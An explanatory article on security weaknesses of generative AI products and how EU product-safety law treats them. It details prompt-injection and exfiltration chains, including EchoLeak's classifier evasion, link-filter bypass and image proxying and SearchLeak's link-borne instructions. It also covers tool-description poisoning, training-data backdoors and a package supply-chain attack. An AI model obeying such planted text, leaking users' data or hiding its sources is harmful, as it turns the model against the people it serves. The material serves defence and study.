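# Cyber vulnerabilities of generative AI systems and their treatment as product failures

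## What is a generative AI product, and when does a security weakness count as a product failure?

The cyber vulnerabilities of generative AI systems are weaknesses that let an outsider take over, corrupt, steal from or shut down such a system. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code or other content in response to a request. It is built around a model, which is a very large collection of numbers. Training on a large amount of data sets these numbers, and they determine the output for a given input. A model on its own is of little use to most people. They use a generative AI product, such as a chatbot, coding assistant or search tool, which consists of a model and the software, data connections, tools and hosting around it.

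Because companies put these products on the market, an attack raises questions of product safety as well as security. When an intruder gets into a chatbot, a security engineer wants to know how, while a product-safety lawyer wants to know whether the company should have sold the chatbot in that state, whether an authority can now make the company fix or withdraw it, and who pays for the damage. The engineer and the lawyer may mean different events when they speak of a failure.

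The difference between a model and a product matters under EU law. "Agent" is the usual word for a product that carries out several steps and acts through tools, for instance by sending email or running code. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, does not define the term, but the Act does cover agents because they are AI systems. When a company builds its agent on somebody else's general-purpose model, the Act regulates both the model and the system, and the two companies may have different duties.

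Using AI to attack other people's systems is a different question, since the product may be working as its user wishes and the victim is someone else. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), which sorted 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms, likewise put AI-assisted malware in a separate category from attacks on AI products.

### The parts of an email assistant

One example is an assistant that reads a person's incoming mail, searches old correspondence, and drafts and sends replies. Outsiders can reach every part of it, some more easily than others.

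| Part | What it does | How an outsider can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces the text and picks the next step | Through the training data, a tampered copy, or ordinary queries |
| Developer's instructions (the "system prompt") | Set the assistant's role and limits | By coaxing the assistant to reveal them, or by altering them where the company stores them |
| Context | Holds everything the model receives at one step: instructions, request, email, earlier exchanges | By sending an email |
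| Document retrieval | Finds relevant files and adds passages to the context | By placing a document where the search will find it |
| Memory | Carries notes from one session to the next | By sending text that the assistant then stores |
| Tools | Send mail, check a calendar, run code | Through a malicious plugin or a misleading tool description |
| Hosting | Runs it all on servers and databases | Through ordinary software flaws and badly configured servers |
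| User accounts | Let the assistant act in its user's name | With stolen passwords or leaked access keys |

The last rows cover familiar weaknesses, because any online service has servers and passwords, but these weaknesses still occur in AI products. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents, appeared in January 2026. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that more than 1,800 exposed installations were leaking keys and credentials within seven days, and that OpenClaw's plugin marketplace held 336 malicious plugins, some of them password stealers disguised as trading bots.

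The context is unusual because an outsider can add text to it without a password, just by emailing the user. The model receives the company's instructions and the outsider's message as a single stretch of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from information. An attacker can therefore write text that the model follows as an instruction, which is called prompt injection.

In *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, Bryan, Severi and colleagues built an assistant of this kind and attacked it with a single email. The work came from Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI products to find their weaknesses. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and had a searchable memory that it could read and write without asking anyone. The first email it received contained an instruction to forward messages about internal code to an outside address, and the assistant stored that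 instruction. Thirty test emails followed, ten of which concerned code and called for a reply. At first the attack worked in four cases out of ten, and it failed in the others only because the assistant had not checked its memory before replying. The researchers then changed the developer's instructions to tell the assistant to check its memory first (a change a developer might make to get better answers), and the forwarding rate rose above 80%.

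The model was the same in both runs. A sensible-looking instruction, combined with an unprotected memory and a tool that could send mail, made the product easier to abuse. The test covered only ten relevant emails and one model, so it can't show how often such attacks succeed in general, but it does show that testing the model alone would have missed the problem. The assistant kept handling unrelated mail correctly, so its owner would have had little reason to suspect anything.

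### Vulnerability, exploit and incident

In that experiment, the vulnerability was that the assistant would store a stranger's instruction without any check. The exploit was the email that took advantage of it. At a real company, the incident would have been the first misdirected confidential message. The distinction matters because a vulnerability can go undiscovered in a product for years, and an exploit can fail.

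The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), which sets security requirements for hardware and software products, defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. A vulnerability is "exploitable" if an adversary could use it effectively under practical operating conditions, and "actively exploited" if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. The Act defines an incident affecting a product's security as one that damages, or could damage, the product's ability to protect the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or functions.

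None of this requires a programming mistake. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a guidance page from a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, also traces vulnerabilities to design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems. The email assistant fits this description because every line of its code may do what the programmer meant.

A vulnerability also doesn't always require an attacker. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability*, and several cover a weakness that someone may exploit on purpose or trigger by accident. Suppose a well-meaning colleague writes, "Please copy me on anything about the new release," and the assistant treats this as a standing order and sends him a message about a salary dispute that happens to mention the release. The red team exploited the same weakness, but no attacker is involved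 here.

### Safety and security

Safety concerns harm to people, and security concerns resistance to an adversary, but more exact definitions differ. In *Formalized Risk Assessment for Safety and Security* (2017), safety means that the system must not harm the world, and security means that the world must not harm the system. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal for translating the two terms into Chinese, where *anquan* commonly means both, takes a similar distinction from the researchers Bloomfield and Rushby. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) instead distinguishes them by intention, with safety covering unintended failures and security covering deliberate attacks.

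A hijacked assistant is only a security case if the test is intention, but it is also a safety case if the test is the direction of harm, because an outsider acts on the assistant and the assistant then acts against its owner. Direction of harm is the more useful test for product law, because the owner suffers the same loss whatever caused it.

Intention still matters a great deal for testing. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019) explains that safety engineers assume random failures and a benevolent operator, while security engineers assume intelligent opponents who keep changing their methods. A brake maker can test a few thousand brakes and estimate how many of the next batch will fail, but a failure rate measured on ordinary emails is a poor guide to how a system will perform when an attacker searches for an email that defeats it. *AI Risk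 Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) describes this gap in language models, where safety measures reduce accidental harm but are not robust enough against deliberate attack.

The two concerns overlap when an intruder can cause the harm that safety engineers set out to prevent. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) describes a laboratory example. Researchers took a medical dataset used to predict patients' doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and added malicious records at a rate of 8%. The predicted dose changed by about 75% for half of the patients. In a clinic, dosing errors of that size could have physically harmed patients.

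EU law builds this overlap into its test of a safe consumer product. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the General Product Safety Regulation, anyone assessing a product must consider, where its nature requires, the cybersecurity features that protect it against "malicious third parties" whose influence might affect its safety. The CRA starts with security and extends to safety. Manufacturers must assess security risks so that they can limit the impact of incidents, including on users' health and safety, and in recital 50 the European Union (2024) acknowledged that other safety risks can follow from a security breach.

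However, the product-safety regulation protects the health and safety of consumers, and an assistant that leaks a contract harms its owner's business without endangering anyone's health. If the same assistant can also unlock the front door, the same weakness becomes a safety risk. Whether a weakness is a safety matter therefore depends as much on what the product can do as on how easily an outsider can steer it.

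### From broken machinery to hijacked agents

Engineers have long listed the ways a system can fail. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) defined a failure mode as "the manner by which a failure is observed". For each part of a system, an analyst recorded the failure modes, their causes, and their effects on the part, the next level up and the whole system, then ranked each mode by severity. For the email assistant, one entry might list mail going to the wrong person as the mode, an instruction in memory as the cause, an extra message leaving the mailbox as the local effect, and a competitor obtaining the company's code as the end effect.

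The 1980 standard did not apply to software. It also separated enemy action from failure, so the effect of a hostile weapon on a pump was analyzed under the name "damage mode", separately from how the pump breaks down.

Kumar and colleagues, from Microsoft and Harvard, brought intentional and unintended failures together in a single document in 2019, though under separate headings. They listed 11 intentional failures, in which an adversary is at work, and six unintended ones, such as a system that fails because its makers never tested it under realistic conditions. In seven of the 11 attacks, they judged, the attacker breaks no traditional rules of access and authorisation. Researchers had, for example, reconstructed a credit-risk model on the BigML platform in under ten minutes with 1,150 queries, all of a kind the service was built to answer. The lawyers and software developers whom Kumar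 and colleagues consulted often pictured an attack as a break-in, which does not describe such cases, and the list was partly meant to give them a better vocabulary.

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) argues, however, that the entries in the 2019 list of failure modes are best read as general kinds of weakness. The CVE catalogue, by contrast, is a public register that gives each known software vulnerability its own number. "Poisoning attack" describes something that can happen to trained models, but determining whether it can happen to a particular product requires evidence about that product.

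By 2025 the products had changed, and Microsoft drew up a new taxonomy for agents, the one that contains the email experiment. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) distinguishes security failures, which compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which affect the responsible use of AI and often harm users or society. It also separates failures peculiar to agents from older ones that agents make worse. Microsoft was now sorting failures by the kind of damage rather than the attacker's intent, but the categories still overlap. Bryan and colleagues list "user harm" as a possible effect of all six of their new security failures. Their safety failures include an agent that must keep adding entries to a database and deletes all the existing ones when space runs short. An intruder could cause the same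 loss by planting an instruction to delete the entries.

The June 2026 version of Microsoft's taxonomy added seven failure modes after a year of attacks on agents already in use. Several concern the connections between components. A plugin can carry hostile instructions in the plain-language description of what it does, without containing any malicious code. An attacker can plant material early in a long session that influences later steps, although no single step looks wrong. The taxonomy also now covers agents that describe their own tools to anyone who asks. This would be an embarrassment in a chatbot, but when the product can act, it shows an attacker how the system is laid out. Microsoft reports that its testers most consistently got past the point where a human must approve an action, and did so "at very high frequency", but it gives no counts. The finding is useful for deciding where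 to test, but is of little use to a buyer estimating how likely an attack is to succeed. Microsoft describes the taxonomy as a threat modelling tool, "not a compliance checklist".

### Where the law steps in

Whether a weakness counts as a failure in law depends on when the product is assessed. Before sale, the test is whether the product is fit for the market. The General Product Safety Regulation allows companies to supply only safe products and requires manufacturers to carry out a risk analysis first, and the CRA requires an assessment of cybersecurity risks. A weakness can breach such rules even if no intruder finds it. However, under the General Product Safety Regulation, a product is not dangerous merely because a safer one exists or is feasible.

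After a product goes on sale, market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check products against the rules, can act against it if it turns out to be dangerous. In EU law, a withdrawal stops a product in the supply chain from reaching the market, and a recall aims to get it back from consumers who already have it. Neither quite suits an assistant that runs on its maker's servers, because consumers have nothing to send back. Under the CRA, a manufacturer who learns that a product falls short of the security requirements must bring it into line with them, withdraw it or recall it. Manufacturers must also deal with vulnerabilities throughout a support period, which is normally at least five years.

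Compensation comes last and is owed only if someone has suffered harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (PLD), which Nannini and colleagues list among the laws that apply to agents alongside the AI Act, makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault. But the injured person must show that the product was defective, which means roughly that it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If an email assistant would obey any stranger but no stranger has written to it yet, its manufacturer may be breaking the rules on sale and still owe nobody compensation.

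## How can text that the system reads be used to hijack it?

An email assistant can follow instructions in a stranger's email because its model receives the developer's instructions and the email as one string of text. Software splits this string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model repeatedly calculates a likely next token and adds it to the string. Nothing in that calculation marks some tokens as commands and others as material to work on. Developers can train a model to favour their instructions over a stranger's, but training only makes this more likely, and a well-worded email may still override the developer's instructions.

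Security engineers often compare the problem with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to a database. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types as a username, a visitor can type SQL instead of a name, and the database will run it. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the username separately, so that the database never runs the username, even if it contains SQL.

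Language models have no such second channel. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the system to approve him, and the model receives that line as the same kind of input as the recruiter's instruction. David C thinks developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection as they can SQL injection. Some products now resist it much better. The programmer Simon Willison notes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's coding agent in a test the company commissioned in July 2026. But the test covered only 72 scenarios, and attackers can try others.

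### Direct and indirect injection

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which he asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the request and print a taunt, and the model printed the taunt. It did so again after he added a warning that the text might contain tricks. A day later, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name "prompt injection", after SQL injection. Willison hoped OpenAI could offer separate channels for instructions and data, but one of its models already had them and was vulnerable to the same attack. By April 2023 he had added that such a fix looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, for models of this design. Perez and Ribeiro (2022) described attacks that aim to replace the model's task or extract the developer's hidden instructions.

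In direct injection, the attacker writes to the model himself. In 2022, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied to posts about remote work. Users soon got it to threaten the president and repeat its own instructions. This embarrassed the startup, but the users gained little from it.

In indirect injection, an attacker plants text where the system will read it while handling someone else's request. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and tried it on real products. When a user opened a web page beside Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, text that the researchers had hidden from human visitors to the page steered the chatbot. They listed emails, imported program code, images, and snippets that users copy from websites into a chat as other possible carriers. An attacker might only need to state a goal, because the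 model could often work out the steps itself. The work shows that the attack was possible but doesn't measure how often it would succeed.

Indirect injection is usually the more serious problem for a product's users. The victim may only have asked for a summary, and the attacker can then use whatever the victim's assistant can access. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that many developers confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to produce something its maker forbids, such as a recipe for napalm. A developer who makes this mistake may conclude that the company that trained the model is responsible for the problem, and release an assistant that follows instructions in any email its owner receives.

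### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, files, internal websites and Teams chats. Outsiders can't use it, but they can email the people who do. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how Ravia's team at the security firm Aim Labs got past several safeguards and used a single email to make Copilot send an employee's private data to an outside server.

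The researchers first had to get Copilot to retrieve their email. Copilot retrieves only material that seems relevant to a question, so they wrote a long email with many sections, each headed as a guide to an ordinary office subject, such as staff induction or leave. They repeated their instructions under every heading, so Copilot was likely to retrieve the email when an employee asked about any of these subjects.

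Microsoft had a classifier trained to recognise prompt injections and stop them before they reached the model. The researchers evaded it by writing as if to a human reader, without mentioning Copilot or AI. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic training examples, since an injection can take any subject, tone or language. More examples would probably help, but some of the difficulty would remain, because a request for an employee to look something up also works as an instruction to an AI assistant.

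To get the data out, the researchers then instructed Copilot to put the most sensitive information it could find into a web address on their own server. Anyone who opened the address would send them the information, because the server logs every address requested from it. Microsoft had anticipated this and used a filter to remove links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. However, Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a simple notation in which a link's address can appear either right beside the link's text or on a separate line with a label. The filter removed only links written the first way.

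At this point the employee would still have had to click. The researchers therefore swapped the link for an image, which a browser loads by itself, and the filter missed the alternative notation here too. What stopped them was the page's content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load images. Their server wasn't on it, but many of Microsoft's own services were. One of these, part of Teams, would fetch any web address that it received. The browser asked Teams for the image, Teams asked the researchers' server, and the secret travelled in the address. (They had already found a similar route through SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it required the victim to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site.)

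Copilot normally cites the documents behind an answer, and a citation might have led the employee to the strange email. The researchers asked the "recipient" never to refer to the email, for compliance reasons, and Copilot did not cite it.

"Zero-click" means the victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The attack still required the victim to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email.

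The link filter and the image policy had flaws familiar to web developers. The filter missed a case, and the policy allowed a service that would fetch anything. Microsoft could repair both, but the classifier is harder to repair because there is no complete list of the ways to phrase a request.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to a timeline compiled from public reports in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft made partial repairs by April and completed the fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim Labs made the flaw public on 11 June. Microsoft scored the severity of the flaw, numbered CVE-2025-32711, at 9.3 out of 10 (GCVE, 2025). Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. They disagreed with Microsoft about whether the damage reached beyond the flawed component and whether an attacker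 could alter data as well as read it.

Nobody has reported a malicious use of EchoLeak. Microsoft told Aim Labs that no customers had been affected, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw three days after publication. Microsoft is in the best position to know because it holds the logs, but outsiders can't check them. The details of the attack come from Aim Labs, whose owner sells protection against such attacks, and Reddy and Gujral did not try to reproduce it. Still, Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3, and it had little reason to do that to its own product if the flaw weren't real.

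Aim Labs published conflicting answers on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to his team's knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. But the Q&A on Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* page mentions a setting that makes Copilot ignore external email. Microsoft may have added this setting when it patched the flaw, since Reddy and Gujral mention reports that the patches added options of this sort. The answer matters for responsibility, because customers can hardly be at fault for not using a setting that didn't exist.

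### The confused deputy

In EchoLeak, Copilot read employee files that it was allowed to read, so no access control failed in the ordinary sense. Computer scientists call this a "confused deputy" problem, a name that comes from a story about a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into something a machine can run.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler had permission to write to the billing file, where it recorded how much computing each customer used, but customers did not. A customer could, however, name the file in which the compiler would save its debugging notes. In the version told in lecture slides from UT Austin, somebody named the billing file, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because the compiler had permission to write there.

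The compiler is the confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. It had permissions from both the company and the customer, and it used the company's permission to carry out the customer's request. In EchoLeak, Copilot was the confused deputy. The sender of the email had no right to see anything inside the company, but Copilot had the employee's broad access and used it on the sender's behalf. The Teams service was arguably a second confused deputy, because the browser would load an image from Teams but not from the attacker, and Teams fetched the attacker's image.

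Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, which are handles that each identify a particular file and carry the permission to use it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for their debugging file, and since nobody could give it a capability they didn't have, the billing file would be safe. This works because the compiler can keep each request together with the permission that came with it. A language model can't reliably do that once an outsider's email and an employee's question are in the same string, which is why David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy".

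### Three conditions for data theft

A buyer can apply Willison's simpler test, the "lethal trifecta", without knowing anything about the model. An attacker can steal data through an assistant that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Willison (2025) applied the test to EchoLeak in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a comment with the same title as Ravia's report. The private data was everything Copilot could find for the employee, the untrusted content was the email, and the way out was the image request that passed through Teams.

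That last condition is easy to overlook. Copilot's chat window could display pictures, and this was enough to send information to strangers, even though Microsoft had not given Copilot a tool for doing so. Willison argues that almost anything that makes a web request meets the condition, including a link that the user might click.

Ravia and Willison disagree about how new the attack was. Ravia calls it an "LLM scope violation" because instructions from an untrusted source made the model draw on trusted data without the user's consent. He argues that a precise name helps engineers build a precise defence, and cites buffer overflows, a broad class of memory errors. He says engineers could design a specific protection against one type, the stack overflow, only after they had distinguished it from the others. Willison replies that the pattern isn't new and doesn't need a name, since models have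 never been able to take account of where their tokens came from. He seems right about the history. In 2023 Greshake and colleagues had already described an attack in which a personal assistant reads an email containing instructions, looks up personal data and sends it on. But Ravia may still be right that a more narrowly defined attack is easier to defend against.

Removing any one of the three conditions stops this kind of theft. But an assistant with no access to private data is much less useful, and one that never reads outside content can't handle email. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such leaks by mid-2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. He says vendors usually responded by blocking the route through which the data was sent out. That prevents the theft unless someone finds another route, and attackers can still instruct the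 model as easily as before.

### SearchLeak

About a year after Microsoft repaired EchoLeak, researchers again stole data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes the attack, which targeted Copilot's company-wide search. A link to the search page can carry search terms in its address, and Copilot treated these terms as instructions. An attacker could therefore write instructions into a link to a genuine Microsoft site and send it to an employee. When the employee clicked the link, Copilot received the instructions as if the employee had typed them.

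In this attack, the text arrives where the user's own request would normally be, as in direct injection, but a third party wrote it and the user is the victim, as in indirect injection. A classifier that screens incoming documents would not check this text. *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) describes an earlier attack in which the security firm Varonis used the same method on the consumer version of Copilot. Varonis's researchers were surprised that it also worked on the business version.

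The instructions told Copilot to find an email, copy its subject line into the address of an image, and include the image in its answer. Microsoft had a safeguard that wrapped each finished answer in a marker that makes a browser display any code as plain text instead of acting on it. But the browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, so it had already requested the image by the time the marker arrived.

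The page's image policy still blocked unknown servers but allowed images from Bing, so the researchers used Bing's search-by-image feature, which fetches a picture from any address it receives. The policy also allowed Bing in 2025, according to the list of permitted sites in Ravia's report.

| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|
| How the instructions got in | In an email that Copilot retrieved | In a link to a genuine Microsoft site |
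| What the victim did | Asked Copilot an ordinary question | Clicked the link |
| Why the image got through | The filter missed one notation | The safeguard acted too late |
| Permitted service that passed on the data | Teams | Bing |
| Microsoft's severity score | 9.3 | 6.5 |
| Repair complete | May 2025 | By 4 June 2026 |

SearchLeak used none of the specific flaws that EchoLeak relied on, which suggests that Microsoft's fixes worked. Reddy and Gujral report, for example, that Copilot began to strip the overlooked kind of link, along with embedded images, from incoming external content. But the overall design of the attack was the same. Copilot again followed instructions in an outsider's text, the browser again loaded an image automatically, and a trusted Microsoft service again fetched whatever address it received. After EchoLeak, it would have been reasonable to check every service on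 the list for the same behaviour.

The gap between the two severity scores makes SearchLeak look much milder than it was. The click that SearchLeak requires accounts for only one point of the difference. The rest comes from Microsoft's judgment that EchoLeak, unlike SearchLeak, reached beyond the flawed component and allowed some alteration of data. The US database, which made neither assumption about EchoLeak, scored it 7.5, one point above SearchLeak's 6.5. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates SearchLeak "Critical" on the company's separate severity scale. It reports no exploitation and tells customers that they don't need to do anything.

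The demonstration extracted only one email's subject line, but services often put one-time login codes in subject lines. Varonis argues that the attack could also have reached meeting notes, salary data and anything else the employee could open. This follows from Copilot's permissions, though the published example doesn't show it.

Microsoft has published other Copilot flaws of the same general type. GCVE (2025) lists an October 2025 entry for a command injection in Copilot for Word that could disclose information. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) covers another in Microsoft 365 Copilot, with a severity score of 7.1 and no known exploitation, and GCVE (2026) lists one more. These entries name the type of flaw but don't explain the attack, so it is unclear from them whether the same design was at fault each time.

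Other companies have also approved addresses that attackers could use. Willison describes a 2025 attack on Salesforce's agent in which researchers registered an expired domain that was still on the list of permitted image sites. In January 2026 researchers attacked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office agent, which could connect only to approved sites. One of these was Anthropic's own service for developers, so the researchers had the agent upload the victim's files to an account they controlled there.

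### Memory and tools

If an attacker hijacks a chatbot with no memory or tools, the result is a bad answer. The chatbot might leave the worst finding out of a summary or recommend a fraudulent website. This can do real damage, particularly when the user can't easily check the answer, but only if the user believes it and acts on it.

Memory lets an attack outlast the conversation in which it began. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that an injection could copy itself into an assistant's memory, and Microsoft's red team later got its test assistant to store a stranger's forwarding order in a similar way. An attacker may also want to steal what the memory contains. In July 2026 Willison reported an attack by Ayush Paul on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which remembers details from past conversations. Anthropic had tried to prevent Claude from sending out those details by restricting the web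 addresses it could visit. Claude could not make up an address, but it could follow links on a page it had already opened. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out its user's details by following the links one at a time. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed Claude's ability to follow links in this way.

When an agent has tools, an attacker can steal data with little action from the user. Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent, could send messages to its user's own inbox without approval. Willison reported in May 2026 that these messages could contain images from outside sites, and that the agent could create download links that needed no password. An attacker could therefore have the agent email its own user, and when the user opened the message, the image request would send the attacker links to the user's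 files.

A restriction on one tool can also fail if the system has another tool that can do the same thing. In November 2025 researchers attacked Antigravity, Google's coding agent, with instructions hidden in tiny print on a web page. Antigravity's file reader was blocked from opening a protected file that held passwords, so the model opened it with a general command tool. Google's page on reporting security flaws already listed data theft by prompt injection as a known issue, so Google was offering the product while it worked on a fix.

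David C advises developers to assume that an attacker who can reach the model can use its tools directly, and to judge the worst case on that assumption. For an agent that can delete records or pay invoices, the worst case can happen without any data leaving the system. Willison's three conditions are a test for data theft, so an agent that can't send information out could be judged safe by that test and still wipe a customer database because of a sentence in an email.

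## How else can an intruder get in?

An intruder who can't hijack an assistant through the text it reads can corrupt the model during training, tamper with third-party software the developer uses, or attack the accounts, servers and code around the model. Some of these attacks would work on any online service. Those that are possible only because there is a model tend to be harder to repair, since a programmer can correct a faulty line of code but can't find and delete one unwanted behavior among the model's billions of numbers.

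### Poisoned training data

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the training data to make the model later misbehave in a chosen way. The attacker often wants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Ordinary testing is likely to miss a backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger.

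In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker did not need to control a certain share of the training data to poison the models they tested. Researchers had assumed that this was necessary, and one earlier experiment used 0.1%. That would make large models safer, because they train on so much text that even 0.1% is an enormous amount to plant. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data.

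Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until it reached the trigger and then produce gibberish. To check, they gave the models 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the output's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

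The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, raising perplexity by more than 200, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Poisoning 0.1% of the text would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may be why the extra clean text did not weaken the attack.

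The number of poisoned examples was also the main factor when the researchers tried other behaviours. They made one model switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. They also poisoned the fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) of Meta's Llama 3.1 so that it would answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

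However, the researchers put the documents straight into the training data. A real attacker would need a developer to collect the poisoned pages and fail to filter them out. Collection seems feasible, since Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. They did not test whether a backdoor planted at this stage survives safety training before release, and the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened as training on clean text continued. A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is also more a nuisance than a danger, and a subtler one, such as making an agent leak files when it reads a certain phrase, might take more documents. A model with 13 billion parameters is small compared with those in today's leading products. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that size protects a model, but it does not show that 250 web pages are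 enough to corrupt a commercial chatbot.

Developers have one advantage, which is that they can inspect both the data and the trained model after the attacker has chosen his documents. A company that builds its product on someone else's model usually can't do this because it doesn't have the training data.

### Files, packages and connectors from suppliers

Many companies download a ready-made model instead of training one. Model files in an older but still common format contain instructions for rebuilding the model, which the computer runs when it loads the file. An attacker can therefore add instructions that give them access to the computer, and the model may still work perfectly. In early 2024 the security firm JFrog reported about a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Newer formats store only the model's numbers, which prevents this attack but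 not a backdoor in those numbers.

AI products also depend on ordinary software packages. LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program use many companies' models through one interface. On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two altered versions to PyPI, the public catalogue from which programmers install software written in Python. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attackers seem to have bypassed the project's normal release process. Their code searched the computer for database passwords, cloud access keys and other secrets, encrypted what it found, and sent it to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own.

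In the first altered version, the malicious code ran only if a program loaded the part of LiteLLM that contained it. The second version added a file that runs without being loaded, so installing the package was enough, as Willison (2026) pointed out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*. This version appeared at 10:52 UTC, according to a timeline in Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. FutureSearch (2026), which first reported the attack to PyPI, noticed it less than an hour later because a mistake in the malicious code made it keep starting new copies of itself until the computer crashed. The attackers then flooded the public discussion of the problem with automated comments and used a maintainer's hijacked account to close it. PyPI blocked the package at 13:38, but the theft could have gone on for much longer if the attackers had written better code.

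LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a tool the project used to scan its software for security problems. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* (2026), a notice from a Turkish university, repeats this explanation. It also repeats LiteLLM's statement that customers who ran its official Docker image were unaffected. A Docker image bundles a program with everything it needs, and this one used fixed versions of its components, so it did not pick up the new release.

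The attack didn't involve a model and would also have worked on a charting package. But LiteLLM was an attractive target because it connects products to their model suppliers, and a computer running it is likely to hold keys to several AI accounts.

Agents add another risk because they can install packages without a programmer looking at them. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes a test by Becca Lynch of NVIDIA's red team. She proposed adding a malicious package to a software project's list of requirements. The coding agent Cursor, running without approvals, installed the package, which gave her control of the computer.

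Connectors, a newer kind of supplier, link an assistant to outside services, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic created. Each connector comes with a plain-language description of its tools, which the assistant adds to the model's context. In April 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack with a connector presented as a source of random daily facts. Some time after it was installed, the connector changed its description to include instructions about a second, genuine connector for WhatsApp. The assistant followed them and sent the user's message history to the attacker's phone number.

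The malicious connector only had to be in the same context as the WhatsApp connector. It never accessed the messages itself, and the WhatsApp connector didn't need to have a flaw. Asking the user for permission helped little, because the user had already approved the WhatsApp tool and the assistant seemed to be sending an ordinary message.

Part of this problem is old, since any software supplier can behave well until customers trust it and then change the product. An assistant could deal with that by asking for approval again whenever a tool's description changes. The rest is prompt injection through a tool description instead of an email. A description that is malicious from the start would still get past a user who doesn't read it. The makers of connectors and of the standard may also disagree about who is responsible. SmarterArticles writes that when OX Security reported a design flaw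 in MCP in April 2026, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was intentional.

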